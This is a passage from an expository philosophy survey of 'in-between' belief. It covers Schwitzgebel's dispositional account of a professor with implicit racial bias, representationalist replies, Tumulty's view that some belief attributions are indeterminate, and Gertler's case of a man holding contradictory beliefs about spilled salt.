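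The argument depends mostly on premise 1. "Enough" is vague, so anyone who accepts that believing is having enough of a profile has nearly accepted the conclusion. But the conclusion does not by itself show that Juliet is an in-between case, just as the vagueness of "tall" does not make a seven-foot man a borderline case of being tall.

### Could the other theories agree?

Schwitzgebel thinks that philosophers with other theories of belief should also accept in-between cases. Functionalists define a belief by its causes and effects, and a state could have some of these without the rest. Interpretationists hold that having a belief depends on fitting a pattern, and people can fit a pattern more or less well, as Dennett himself emphasises.

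Representationalists seem less likely to agree, because a mind either contains a certain representation or does not. But to count as a belief, a representation must also have the right role in a person's thinking, since early vision involves representations that nobody would call beliefs. Schwitzgebel argues that a representation could fill this role only partly. He says the picture of a "belief box" makes belief look like a yes-or-no matter. A representationalist could still insist that every representation either passes or fails a strict test for the role, but would then have to say what the test is.

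### Ten of Juliet's dispositions

Comparing Juliet with someone who plainly believes that the races are intellectually equal can show whether she is in between. The table lists ten dispositions of such a person, chosen only as illustrations. The marks follow Schwitzgebel's description of Juliet.

| Disposition | Kind | In Juliet |
|---|---|---|
| Judges that the races are equal when the question comes up | Cognitive | Present |
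| Defends this view in argument | Behavioural | Present |
| Feels shock at openly racist opinions | Felt | Present |
| Condemns those opinions | Behavioural | Present |
| Interprets black students' comments as fairly as anyone else's | Cognitive | Mixed: sometimes, with effort |
| Recognises a black applicant's intelligence from good evidence | Cognitive | Mixed: needs more evidence than for a white applicant |
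| Finds that black students look as bright as others on the first day | Felt | Absent |
| Is no more surprised by an excellent essay from a black student | Felt | Absent |
| Grades black students' work by the same standard | Behavioural | Absent |
| Expects as much wit from a black cashier as from a white one | Cognitive | Absent |

The gaps are in thought as well as behaviour. Juliet's expectations about the cashier, for example, don't fit the profile, although some of her behaviour, such as her arguing, does.

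If each "present" counts as 1 and each "mixed" as ½, Juliet scores 5 out of 10. A hypothetical colleague, Nora, has read some bad research and argues in debates that the races are not equal, but she treats and judges each student without bias. Nora lacks the first four dispositions and has the last four. If she is mixed on the other two, she also scores 5. Despite their equal scores, a black student would have good reason to prefer Nora's class, and a debate organiser who needed a speaker for equality would want Juliet.

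The score also depends on how one counts dispositions. If marking essays and marking exams were separate entries, Juliet would score worse, though nothing about her would have changed. Giving the central dispositions more weight would not solve the problem, because which ones matter most depends on why someone is asking.

Schwitzgebel compares Juliet to his computer, which is almost always stable but tends to crash after he has printed something. He could tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that it is stable, and tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. But to describe the computer accurately to someone whose purpose he didn't know, he would have to say when it crashes. After that, it would be odd to ask whether the computer is really stable. Similarly, he holds that once someone has fully described Juliet's dispositions, nothing about her belief remains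 to be discovered.

### The glass floor and the passing thought

Almost nobody matches a profile perfectly, so Schwitzgebel needs to avoid turning every belief into an in-between one. He still counts the man trembling on the glass floor as a believer because he regards the man's departure from the profile as narrow and arguably excused. The man's inferences matter most. His trembling does not lead him to conclude that the engineers were careless or that the people beside him are about to die, whereas Juliet's bias does affect her conclusions.

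Kaipeng, the Stoic who trembles on the battlefield, differs from the man on the glass floor because most of his reactions are those of someone who thinks death is bad. Besides trembling, he regrets the death of a good person, and not only for the sake of those who will miss her. He also tries to avoid his own death for reasons that go beyond duty.

A person's profile can also match a belief for only a moment. In his 2012 paper, Schwitzgebel changes the example so that Juliet sincerely holds that all races are equally beautiful, but is more attracted to white faces and bodies. As she watches a black child and a white child playing at the beach, the thought occurs to her that black skin is really more beautiful. If all her reactions briefly fit this thought, Schwitzgebel says that she judges it to be true, although she will not go on believing it. If she has little more than a readiness to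 say the words with a feeling of sincerity, he calls the thought a "wraith" of a judgement. If her reactions are mixed even at that moment, the judgement is also in between. On this view, a feeling of sincerity does not guarantee that a person has judged anything.

### The logic of "neither"

In ordinary two-valued logic, every statement is either true or false. By the law of excluded middle, either Juliet believes that the races are equal or she does not. It is therefore unclear how it can be "not quite right" to say either.

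Schwitzgebel finds it convenient to give up both principles when dealing with vague words. He thinks philosophers should treat logics as tools and choose one that suits the subject. On this view, "Juliet believes that the races are equal" is neither true nor false.

He also shows how someone who keeps two-valued logic could state the view. Such a person could count "Juliet believes it" as true only if she determinately believes it, and as false in every other case. It would then be false that she believes the races are equal, and also false that she believes they are not. But it would be true that she "in-between believes" each of these propositions. Nothing contradictory follows, because failing to believe something is different from believing the opposite. (Schwitzgebel does hold that nobody can determinately believe both.)

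The two-valued version has the awkward result that "Juliet does not believe that the races are equal" is simply true, just as it would be of a committed racist. Only the extra term, "in-between believes", distinguishes her from the racist.

Neither version removes the vagueness. Suppose Juliet's bias fades over twenty years, until she is an egalitarian in every respect. At the start she is in between, and at the end she fully believes, but there will be years when it is unclear whether she is still in between. Adding another category for those years would create a blurred boundary on each side of it. Schwitzgebel accepts this, since he thinks few things in nature have sharp edges. "In between" is therefore an imprecise third answer alongside "yes" and "no", and a listener who hears it needs to ask for details.

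### The objection from stored representations

In *Against dispositionalism*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that a dispositional profile describes what a person is apt to do but does not explain why she does it. They think the explanation requires representations stored in her mind, and that these representations are her beliefs.

They first deny that in-between cases are a problem for them. A belief can be stored without being accessible, and accessibility comes in degrees. Someone may be unable to recall a name but still recognise it, so behaviour can change gradually even if a belief is either stored or not. They suggest that separate parts of Juliet's mind store an egalitarian belief and a racist one. She uses the egalitarian belief when she speaks and plans, while the racist one drives her less deliberate behaviour.

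Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, also think that Schwitzgebel groups together several different conditions. Someone who slowly forgets an old friend's name has trouble accessing a belief. Antonio, who feels sure of God in church but not in the seminar room, has contradictory beliefs. They suspect that Ben and the Juliet of the beauty example each have a conscious belief in tension with some unconscious state. They mention blindsight as a model, in which people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still steer around obstacles there.

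Representationalists disagree about Juliet. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum give her two beliefs, whereas Moore and Botterill give her one, along with an unconscious state that has physiological effects. Moore and Botterill's description fits a woman whose pulse quickens at certain photographs better than it fits a professor who concludes that an applicant is not very clever. Sorting the cases by cause is still an advantage if it helps predict what would change them. Ben, unlike Juliet, needs better access to a belief he already has.

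### What representations might explain

Much of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's case comes from psychology. In a 1956 study by Jerome Bruner and colleagues, some people had to make a pile of the spades and clubs in a pack, and others a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both instructions describe the same cards, but people given the negative one were slower and made more mistakes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that this is because the two groups represented the task differently. Someone following the negative instruction recognises a spade and then has to work out that it is neither a diamond nor a heart. A dispositionalist could say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but that restates the result without explaining it.

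Other experiments concern changes of belief. Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people do a pointless task, turning knobs, and then asked them to tell the next participants that it was fun. Those who received $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 seemed a good enough reason to lie, whereas people who lied for $1 reconciled the lie with their belief that they were good people by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Psychologists call the discomfort of such conflicts cognitive dissonance. People also tend to raise their opinion of an item after choosing it over a similar one, even if they have amnesia and cannot form new conscious memories.

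Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum use dissonance to explain one of Schwitzgebel's examples. Geraldine sincerely denies that her son smokes marijuana, but she is afraid and suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She also deplores a friend's parenting because the friend's daughter uses drugs, a detail Schwitzgebel includes without explaining. According to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, Geraldine activates two conflicting beliefs about her son and relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend.

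In the "sleeper effect", people reject a claim because they distrust its source, but find it more convincing over time. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask how a disposition could grow stronger while nobody is exercising it. They also cite a 2012 experiment on unconscious inference. People read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". When a 3 then flashed up too briefly for them to notice, they responded faster to an 8. An unnoticed 8 did not speed up their responses to a 3. One would expect this if the mind automatically applies a rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Such a rule needs representations with the right structure to work on.

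These findings make it very plausible that human thinking depends on representations. They do not establish that Juliet's mind stores a racist belief, since none of the experiments involved a conflict like hers. They also do not show that a belief is whatever explains the pattern in someone's behaviour, rather than the pattern itself. Similarly, discoveries about the nervous system might explain why some people lose their tempers easily, but "hot-tempered" could still refer to the pattern rather than its cause.

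Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum foresee this comparison. Knowing that someone is conscientious helps us predict that the dishes will be clean, they say, but the trait is not one of the causes of the clean dishes. Beliefs must be causes, they argue, because when someone infers one thing from another, the earlier beliefs bring about the new one. A dispositionalist might reply that the cause is the underlying basis of the disposition. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think it hopeless to look for a particular type of brain state for each belief, and if the basis is a mental representation, dispositionalism has become representationalism.

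### Schwitzgebel's replies

Schwitzgebel had already said that beliefs are no worse off as causes than other dispositions. If a vase's fragility can cause it to break when someone drops it, a belief can cause an assertion. If fragility is not really a cause, philosophers have to explain why people talk as though it were, and that explanation will also cover beliefs. He was also open to identifying a particular person's belief with whatever underlies her dispositions at the time. This avoids having to find one type of brain state for each belief, but it concedes that the underlying state is the cause.

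His broader reply is that a theory of belief should not depend on a guess about how the mind works. A dispositionalist can accept any mechanism that psychologists discover, including representations, but does not expect to find a separate item for each belief people ascribe. In 2000 Schwitzgebel offered his account as a supplement to representational approaches and allowed that an advanced neuroscience might one day make it obsolete. He has since attacked those approaches, and the main dispute is over which representations a mind is supposed to contain.

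Schwitzgebel believes that there are eight planets. Does he also believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than 127, and more than just the four inner ones? A dispositionalist can say that the profiles for these beliefs overlap, and that the descriptions become gradually less apt. If beliefs are stored representations, there should be a definite answer about which of these he has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept this and say that experiments could find the answer, since people should, other things being equal, confirm something they have stored faster than something they must infer. They add that recalling a long-unused password may nevertheless take longer than working out something new.

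Schwitzgebel (2025) returns to the question in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, this time criticising what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, in the spirit of Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, a person who believes something normally has a representation with exactly that content. Apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either present or absent. Actions and inferences result from specific representations interacting because of their content.

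His example is Cynthia, who knows that her refrigerator door holds four bottles of Lucky Lager. She seems to believe that there are fewer than 100 beers in the fridge, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Since her mind cannot store infinitely many sentences, representationalists distinguish a few stored "core" beliefs from "tacit" ones that she could quickly derive from them. But people can quickly derive things they do not yet believe. For example, a number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3, but few people who know the rule believed this before doing the sum.

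Schwitzgebel also argues that a person with contradictory representations might tacitly believe everything, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. This argument is less persuasive against Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think the mind stores conflicting beliefs separately and so may never combine them in an inference.

Schwitzgebel doubts that response times could separate core from tacit beliefs, because they also depend on how long people take to process the words and on much else. A distinction can be real even if it is hard to test, but representationalists would face the same difficulty with Juliet. Her mind might store the general claim that black people are less intelligent, a claim about her students only, or just a habit of expecting less that she has never put in general terms. Her surprise at a good essay fits all three, and nobody has proposed an experiment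 that would tell them apart.

The 2025 piece comes from Schwitzgebel's chapter in *The Nature of Belief*, a collection he edited with Jonathan Lewis-Jong, published in April 2026. The chapter raises a related problem about what causes actions. When Cynthia gets up to fetch a beer, is the cause the belief that there is beer in the fridge or the belief that there is Lucky Lager in the door? Schwitzgebel thinks the question has no single correct answer, but a theory on which specific representations cause each action requires one.

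In *Lack of Attitude* (2026), a chapter in the same collection, Tim Crane and Katalin Farkas reject both the view that beliefs are dispositions and the view that they are representations, and propose a more complex account based on models. They regard statements about what people believe, like statements about character, as idealisations that we cannot do without.

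## Attributions that are neither true nor false

Tumulty agrees with Schwitzgebel that Juliet is an in-between case. Her own thesis is that some attributions (statements about what someone believes) are neither determinately true nor determinately false, but can still be the right thing to say.

This thesis does not depend on a broad dispositional account of belief. It would hold even if believing something were only a matter of being disposed to judge it true. People show a disposition when other things are equal, but it can be indeterminate whether other things are equal. So when a person fails to make the judgement, it would sometimes be indeterminate whether they have the belief. Tumulty also goes further than Schwitzgebel in asking what attributions are for, since if many of them are not true, people must have some reason for making them other than their truth.

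She thinks some belief attributions are simply true, such as that Michelle Obama believes her husband was born in Hawaii. Juliet, however, just doesn't fully believe that the races are equal, and being in between is not a special kind of belief that Juliet definitely has.

### The determinacy view

On the determinacy view, which Tumulty opposes, every attribution of belief is either true or false, and a second, conflicting state explains any behaviour that the belief doesn't. If Juliet has the egalitarian belief, then another state, whether a racist belief, a fear or an alief, must explain her grading. If she has only the racist belief, some other state, perhaps a desire, must explain why she speaks up for equality.

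This view combines a claim about truth with a claim about explanation, and a philosopher could accept one without the other. For example, she might hold that every attribution is true or false, but that people sometimes fail to act on a belief even when they are in no second state that conflicts with it.

Tumulty accepts that a conflicting state is sometimes the right explanation but denies that it always is, so she needs only one good counterexample. Her case is therefore partly independent of the wider dispute about whether "believes" is a vague word. Archer (2018) denies that it is in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate*, while Keefe (2026) argues in *Vague beliefs and reasoning* that borderline beliefs are pervasive and important.

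### The argument from forgetting

The counterexample is Frances, who was overwhelmed with work and forgot her friend Harry's birthday. Even in early April, if someone had asked her for the date, she would have given the right one and then exclaimed that she had totally forgotten. On the day itself, does she believe that Harry's birthday is 13 April?

If Frances doesn't believe that Harry's birthday is on the correct date, she might believe it is on another date, perhaps in August, but then she would be misinformed, and she is not. Or she might have no belief about the date, like a new colleague of Harry's who has never wondered about it. Neither Frances nor the colleague wishes Harry a happy birthday on the day, but only Frances could have told you the date in March.

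A defender of determinacy could try to separate Frances from the colleague with Robert Audi's distinction between a dispositional belief and a mere disposition to believe. Frances would no longer believe that Harry's birthday is on 13 April, but she would be disposed to form that belief. Tumulty replies that the colleague may be disposed to form it too, but would usually need evidence, such as Harry's word or his personnel file. A display of birthday cakes, a photograph of Harry or a child boasting about her presents could remind Frances of the date. None of these is evidence of the date, so they seem to make her recall something rather than form a new belief.

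Suppose instead that Frances does believe it. On the determinacy view, a second state must then explain why she didn't act on her belief. If its content is that today is not Harry's birthday, she again has something false in mind. If its content is closer to "Harry; not important", she forgot because she had judged Harry or his birthday insignificant, which makes her lapse a slight. But people often forget things without having decided that they don't matter, such as a friend's strawberry allergy or an agreement to meet at a café at four.

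Tumulty concludes that Frances was not fully acting as someone with the belief would. "She forgot" is a shorter way of saying so, and it does not commit the speaker to her having any further state of mind about Harry.

### "It never occurred to her"

A defender of determinacy might say that Frances had the belief all along, but that it did not occur to her on the day. Tumulty objects that the defender must also explain why it did not occur to her, and why her failure to call is not evidence that she lacks the belief. A conflicting state would explain both. Someone who thinks Frances is in between believing and not believing does not need to explain the evidence away, because he does not attribute the belief to her.

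But Frances's workload may also explain why she forgot while leaving her belief intact. Tumulty illustrates excuses with someone who misses a circus performance. He may still be generally disposed to go to circuses if he was ill, but probably not if he has a persistent delusion that ringmasters are hired assassins. Being swamped with work seems more like the illness, since it has nothing to do with Harry.

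The details of the case also favour this answer. Forgetting a date is different from forgetting to do something about it, and Frances could still give the date as soon as anyone asked. The cakes and the photograph, which count against Audi's distinction, suggest that the information was in her memory throughout. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that a mind can store a belief without ready access to it, could say that she had the belief but failed to retrieve it.

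The argument therefore succeeds against the claim about explanation, but not against the claim about truth. To challenge the claim about truth, Tumulty could point out that an excuse gets weaker each time it is used. If Frances could recite the date but missed the birthday ten years in a row, pressure of work would be a poor excuse, and there would be no exact year in which it became one. But that would be Schwitzgebel's argument from vagueness again, with forgetting only as an example.

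Defenders could also object that they never meant their view to cover ordinary forgetting. Tumulty answers that they use very similar examples themselves, such as people who know that a road is closed, or that the knives are now on the other side of the stove, but still drive or reach the old way. The only difference Tumulty sees is that a driver who takes the same route every day soon comes to the closed road, whereas Frances may have to wait until she runs into Harry or passes a bakery.

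The cases also differ because the driver has an old habit of taking that road, which competes with what he has learned, whereas Frances has no habit of ignoring Harry's birthday. A second state therefore explains his mistake well but hers poorly. This makes Frances's case a less useful guide to the other puzzling cases, but it does not rescue the determinacy view, whose defenders need an account of all of them, including hers.

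### Singing a tune badly

Tumulty thinks that a person can fail at some mental activities without succeeding at another. Juliet, for example, may fall short of fully believing in racial equality without being in some other state about racial inequality. Similarly, someone who can't quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing a different song. Infidelity is different, because Harry can be unfaithful to a partner only by succeeding at something else, such as having an affair or a one-night stand.

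In everyday speech, denying that someone believes something often doesn't imply that they believe the opposite. A person who doesn't really think you are wonderful may never have given you enough thought. In some psychology experiments, two people swap places while a participant is talking to them, and the participant doesn't notice. An observer can say that the participant doesn't realise there are two people without meaning that she believes there is only one, because she may not have paid enough attention to have a view.

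These examples are good reasons not to infer a second state from every failure. They don't show that any attribution lacks a truth value, since "she thinks you are wonderful" may be plainly false if she has hardly thought about you.

They also don't show that Juliet has no second state. A singer who misses notes at random is just singing badly, but if her mistakes kept matching another song, her listeners would suspect she had that song in mind. Nearly all of Juliet's mistakes go in one direction. In Tumulty's version of the case, she works harder to find a good idea in a white student's confused prose than in a black student's. If she were only failing to apply her egalitarian view, her judgements might be careless, but they would not obviously favour white students.

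Even forgetting can be lopsided in this way. In *Mnemonic agency?*, Trakas describes an employer who, when considering a promotion, forgets the male candidate's mistakes and the accomplishments of women and Black employees. The forgetting is unintentional, but chance or overwork would not explain the pattern. As a pluralist, Tumulty can say that a conflicting state is at work in such cases. Juliet's may be one of them, which makes her a weaker example of indeterminacy than she first appears.

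### How attributions shape people

Tumulty's other argument concerns the purpose of folk psychology, the everyday practice of describing and explaining people by their attitudes. On the standard view, as Peters describes it in *The Complementarity of Mindshaping and Mindreading*, the practice is mainly for mindreading, which means detecting other people's mental states and using them to explain and predict behaviour. McGeer's *Mind-making practices* (2015) instead defends a "regulative" view, on which attributions also help to shape the people they describe.

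Suppose a neighbour tells you that she doesn't mind feeding your cat while you are away, though she still minds a little. You rely on her, and she does not want to let you down, so she tries to become the willing helper she described. By the time you leave, what she said may have become true. People also shape each other. A parent may tell a complaining child that if she really wants to warm up, she should put on her jumper, and the child learns what someone with that desire ought to do.

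Zawidzki similarly regards concepts of mental states as tools that make people more predictable, and so better at coordinating with each other. *Enculturating folk-psychologists* goes further and presents successful mindreading as largely a result of this "mindshaping". Peters thinks neither comes first, since people also need to read minds to shape them well. For example, a friend who wants to correct Juliet first has to notice what she is like.

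Tumulty supports indeterminacy with the example of telling a smoker "You really want to quit" while he searches a bag for loose cigarettes. On the determinacy view, this is false unless he fully has the desire, and the speaker can see evidence that he doesn't. If people often talk this way, the view implies that they often say things that are false by standards they know and accept. Tumulty finds it more natural to treat many such statements as neither true nor false, and as partly exhortation. She also finds it more sensible to allow for intermediate stages as the smoker changes than to insist that the statement becomes true at a specific point.

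But the fact that an attribution works as an exhortation is a weak reason to think it is neither true nor false. When a child has just hit her brother, a parent may say "We don't hit people in this family". This is false as a description but still works as a rule. The point about intermediate stages is better, but it rests on vagueness, and one can accept it without the regulative view. Tumulty concedes that the determinacy view is technically compatible with the regulative one, and argues only that they fit together awkwardly.

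### Kinds of attribution

The regulative view better explains why people might sometimes say that Juliet believes in racial equality and sometimes that she doesn't. Tumulty calls an attribution "flatly true" if it accurately describes a state the person is determinately in. Attributions that aren't flatly true can still be appropriate for other reasons.

| Kind of attribution | Example | Why it is appropriate |
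|---|---|---|
| Convenient | The older student tells the new one that Juliet thinks white students are smarter | It tells the new student what she wants to know about the class, without a long list of Juliet's dispositions |
| Corrective | A friend tells Juliet that she believes the races are unequal | It may bring her up short and make her examine her conduct |
| Aspirational | Juliet, who has begun to change how she treats students, says that she believes the races are equal | It commits her to an aim that she is on the way to achieving |
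| Flatly true | Someone says that Michelle Obama believes her husband was born in Hawaii | She has the belief |

A convenient attribution is acceptable only if the listener will not draw the wrong conclusions from it. At a diving competition, someone might tell a friend "The judges think your wife is the best diver", though none of the judges knows whose wife she is. The judges lack some of the dispositions that go with this belief, since they wouldn't congratulate him if they met him, but the friend understands this. Likewise, the older student can count on the new student not to infer that Juliet argues for white superiority.

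Corrective and aspirational attributions are both used to change Juliet, but only the aspirational one is on its way to becoming flatly true. The friend who corrects her by saying that she believes the races are unequal hopes that this attribution never becomes flatly true. People can also attribute a thought that someone merely ought to have. Tumulty borrows an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a pupil reads out an ill-prepared essay and says that a spark is produced in the carburettor. The teacher asks the class what he means, and another pupil answers, "He means the cylinder, sir." The first pupil may never have thought of the cylinder, but he should be talking about it if he wants to make sense of engines.

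### Could false attributions do the same work?

A defender of determinacy can say that corrective and aspirational attributions are false but useful. A follower of Gendler, for example, would say that Juliet has racist aliefs but no racist belief. He could still tell her that she believes the races are unequal, because hearing this might prompt her to change. Tumulty admits that everyday practice could permit such false attributions. But people generally prefer true statements to false ones, so she thinks the defender must explain why they make so many false attributions.

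Her own view requires a similar explanation, because an indeterminate attribution is not true either. She could say that it is partly accurate, since Juliet has part of the relevant profile, but false statements can be nearly accurate too. People say "It's three o'clock" at two minutes to three because it is close enough, even though it is false. The usefulness of an attribution therefore gives little reason to prefer either view.

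### Does indeterminacy excuse people?

Another objection is that people will mistake encouragement for praise. If Juliet's friends tell her that she believes in equality, hoping to help her live up to it, she may conclude that she has nothing left to do. Tumulty replies that the determinacy view is no safer in this respect. She adds that the objection depends on assuming that people stop trying to improve when they hear a flattering attribution, whereas on the regulative view they try to keep their behaviour in line with what others expect. But how people respond is an empirical question, and assuming the regulative view does not settle it.

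Indeterminacy might also give people an excuse. A man whose colleagues accuse him of sexism could reply that it is neither true nor false that he has sexist beliefs. But Tumulty sees an advantage in indeterminacy, because people may be less defensive and more willing to change if they only have to admit that they don't fully believe in equality.

Someone who is in between believing and not believing something can still be to blame. Trakas observes that people commonly blame those who forget, for example, their mother's birthday, even though nobody forgets it on purpose. They can do this without first deciding whether the person still believed, on the day, that it was her birthday.

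### Impressions that resist correction

Juliet's aspirational attribution will become straightforwardly true only if her thoughts and feelings change along with her conduct. *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?*, a discussion of Zawidzki's work, similarly requires mindshaping in general to shape a person's mind and not merely her behaviour. Although Juliet can decide to mark more carefully, she can't simply decide that a black student will look bright to her on the first day of term.

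In her 2020 book *Alien Experience*, Tumulty discusses experiences that people would rather not have. We already know that people can feel alienated from a desire. A parent may be disgusted that she still wants to smoke even when she thinks about dying while her children are young. Tumulty argues that we should take just as seriously the suspicion that another person's voice would sound less shrill to us if we were better people. She thinks this means reconsidering what self-control is and how experiences relate to a person's standing commitments. A public commitment to equality might improve Juliet's grading long before it changed her first impressions. Until those changed, the attribution would still be aspirational.

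### Belief or preference?

In *The Limits of the Doxastic* ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"), Crane and Farkas (2022) agree with Schwitzgebel that once someone has fully described Juliet's dispositions, nothing remains to be discovered about her unconscious mind. But they argue that it can also be indeterminate whether a disposition reflects a belief or some other attitude. An employer who keeps choosing men may believe women are just as able but feel more comfortable with men. Juliet may likewise believe that the races are equal but let a preference for white students affect her evaluations. Or her preferences may not affect her evaluations, and she may instead be ambivalent about whether the races are equally intelligent. Observers could check whether her preferences sway her on subjects unrelated to race, but Crane and Farkas hold that her dispositions may not settle which explanation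 is correct.

Crane and Farkas compare a belief attribution to a scientific model, which makes sense of a messy reality by simplifying it. People also model themselves. Sally, for example, is certain that dairy cows can suffer, but she can't accept that a cow's life matters as a person's does, and her children enjoy cheese. On reflection, she might conclude that she doesn't really believe farm animals matter enough for her to change her habits. Or she might reflect on the same facts and become a vegan. Crane and Farkas hold that there may be no fact about whether she has discovered what she already believed or made up her mind.

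This fits well with the regulative view, on which stating a belief can help create it. But if Sally could have gone either way, it seems more natural to say that she made up her mind. That would still support Tumulty, since before she did, it need not have been determinately true or false that Sally believed buying milk was wrong.

Unlike Sally, Juliet is not undecided. Borgoni (2014), in *Dissonance and Irrationality*, objects that Schwitzgebel's in-between account gives the wrong results when people attribute beliefs to themselves, and that it misses the psychological conflict in such cases. When Juliet says "I believe that the races are equal", she seems to be reporting a conviction. Tumulty could call this statement aspirational, but Juliet may make it before she has any idea that she needs to change. And if she feels pulled in both directions as she grades an essay, "not fully believing"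 leaves out much of her state of mind. Borgoni holds that in the relevant cases the person has two contradictory beliefs.

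## Holding two inconsistent beliefs

On the contradictory belief view, Juliet believes that the races are intellectually equal and also believes that they are not. She can hold both beliefs without accepting a contradiction, because she may never put them together.

### Two beliefs or one contradiction

Let p be the claim that spilling salt brings bad luck. The table separates four conditions that are easy to confuse.

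| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Not believing p | Someone who has never heard of the superstition |
| Believing not-p | Someone who has heard of it and thinks it is false |
| Believing p and believing not-p | Nick, if he has both beliefs |
| Believing "p and not-p" | Someone who accepts the single claim that spilling salt does and does not bring bad luck |

Saying that Nick believes p and does not believe p is a contradiction, but saying that he believes p and also believes not-p is not, even though the two beliefs are inconsistent. The second description leads to a contradiction only if we assume that anyone who believes not-p does not believe p. That is usually true, but philosophers disagree about whether it is always true.

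On another principle, anyone who believes two claims also believes the claim that joins them with "and", so Nick's two beliefs would give him one contradictory belief. People often break this principle because they don't think of the two claims together. Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, defend inconsistent beliefs but take no position on whether a single belief can have inconsistent content. Ruth Marcus argued that nobody can believe something impossible, though Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, reviews her arguments without endorsing them. Even if Marcus was right, Nick could have both beliefs, since it is possible for salt to bring bad luck and also possible for it to be harmless.

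### Finding out what one believes

Gertler introduces Nick in an argument about how people know their own beliefs. Gareth Evans had pointed out in 1982 that someone who wants to know whether she expects a third world war usually thinks about the state of the world rather than examining her own mind. She would do the same to work out whether there will be such a war. Philosophers call this the method of transparency, because she "looks through" her belief to what it is about.

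Alex Byrne turned the method into a rule, which he called BEL: "If p, believe that you believe that p." A person follows it by trying to find out whether p is true and, if she concludes that it is, taking herself to believe it. If she looks out of the window and judges that it is raining, she can safely conclude that she believes it is raining, even if the water is coming from a neighbour's hose. The rule is therefore more reliable than most ways of learning about other people's minds, and it works only for one's own. Byrne tentatively concluded that it explains why people have privileged access to what they believe.

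Gertler objects that the method can create a judgement instead of revealing one. The woman at the window may have had no view about the weather until the question led her to look and judge that it was raining. Her report is true by the time she gives it, but it doesn't show what she believed when she heard the question. Gertler compares BEL with a rule for finding out whether your toes are wiggling: try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, believe that they are wiggling. A belief formed this way is always true, but it isn't about what your toes were doing before you tried.

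The method seems better suited to implicit beliefs, such as the belief that there are no bicycles on the moon, because asking oneself whether there are any can bring the belief out. But someone who wants to learn what she already believed can't look up the answer. Gertler compares her to a diner facing a mirrored wall who is asked whether she can see in the mirror who is sitting behind her. Turning round would tell her who it is, but not whether she can see this in the mirror. Similarly, someone who asks herself about bicycles on the moon is thinking about the moon, but she has to rely on information already in her mind. For this reason, Gertler considers the method a way of looking inward after all.

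Standing beliefs formed long ago raise a further difficulty. Gertler's example, loosely based on research by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft, is Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. When someone asks what she thinks will become of the relationship, she happens to be worried about money, and Schroeder, who is obsessed with the piano, is unlikely to earn much. She answers that she doubts they will ever marry. The evidence that came to mind was easy to put into words but was a poor sample of what had led her to expect a marriage. Having said this, she may also start to believe it. An observer who heard only her answer would not know that she had believed the opposite a minute earlier.

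### Nick's two attitudes

Nick's superstition is harder to get rid of. When someone asks whether he believes spilling salt brings bad luck, he goes over the evidence, concludes that it doesn't, and says no, but he still feels the dread and performs the ritual. To decide what he believes, Gertler offers two sets of conditions and takes each set to be roughly sufficient for having a standing belief.

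The first set concerns memory. Someone believes that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark if she has endorsed this claim, has stored it, and can readily recall it. The second set concerns action and feeling. Other things being equal, someone believes that spilling salt brings bad luck if she

- tries not to spill salt when she wants to avoid bad luck,
- tries to spill it when she wants to have bad luck, and
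- is afraid when she wants to avoid bad luck and thinks she has spilled some.

Nick meets the memory conditions for the claim that spilling salt is harmless. He worked this out as an adult, remembers it, and may argue the point with superstitious relatives. He also meets the action conditions for the claim that spilling salt brings bad luck. If meeting either set of conditions is enough for belief, he believes both claims.

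In the memory conditions, "recall" has to mean recalling something as true. Most adults who once believed in Father Christmas endorsed the claim that he brings presents and can still bring it to mind, but they no longer believe it. Gertler calls both sets of conditions first approximations and suggests a possible refinement to the memory conditions.

Of the action conditions, the one about wanting bad luck best distinguishes belief from fear. A conditioned dread of spilled salt would explain why Nick is careful with the salt cellar, but it would not so easily explain why he spills salt on purpose when he is in a self-destructive mood. His behaviour changes with what he wants, as it would if a belief about the effects of spilling salt guided it, whereas Gendler's aliefs are supposed to activate responses directly. A defender of alief could reply that Nick knows how spilled salt makes him feel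 and seeks out that feeling. To rule this out, we would need to know whether he also expects something bad to happen. Gertler regards her disagreement with Gendler as mostly verbal, but she worries that reserving "belief" for attitudes that follow the evidence makes people sound more rational than they are.

Nick cannot discover his superstitious belief by the method of transparency, but he can discover it another way. He imagines salt falling from a shaker in his hand, notices foreboding and an urge to throw a pinch, and concludes that he must still believe in the superstition. He never considers whether spilling salt really brings bad luck.

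This argument requires only that Nick has the superstitious belief. Gertler discusses the other belief because Byrne suggested an objection, namely that transparency does work for Nick, since it correctly reveals his belief that salt is harmless. Gertler agrees that he may have that belief. If he does, he has two contradictory standing beliefs, which she finds plausible because so many kinds of disposition are connected with belief. A critic who insisted that he can have only one would have to decide whether the memory conditions or the action conditions matter more. Gertler does not think the memory conditions are more closely linked to belief than the action conditions are, although she does not defend this in detail.

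### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it would be absurd for someone to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence could be true, since it often rains without a particular person believing it. It is just as absurd to say "It isn't raining, but I believe that it is." The puzzle is to explain why these sentences are absurd to say.

After imagining the falling salt, Nick could say something very similar: "Spilling salt does not bring bad luck, but I believe that it does." A defender of transparency can object that Gertler's account must contain a mistake if it allows a sensible person to say this.

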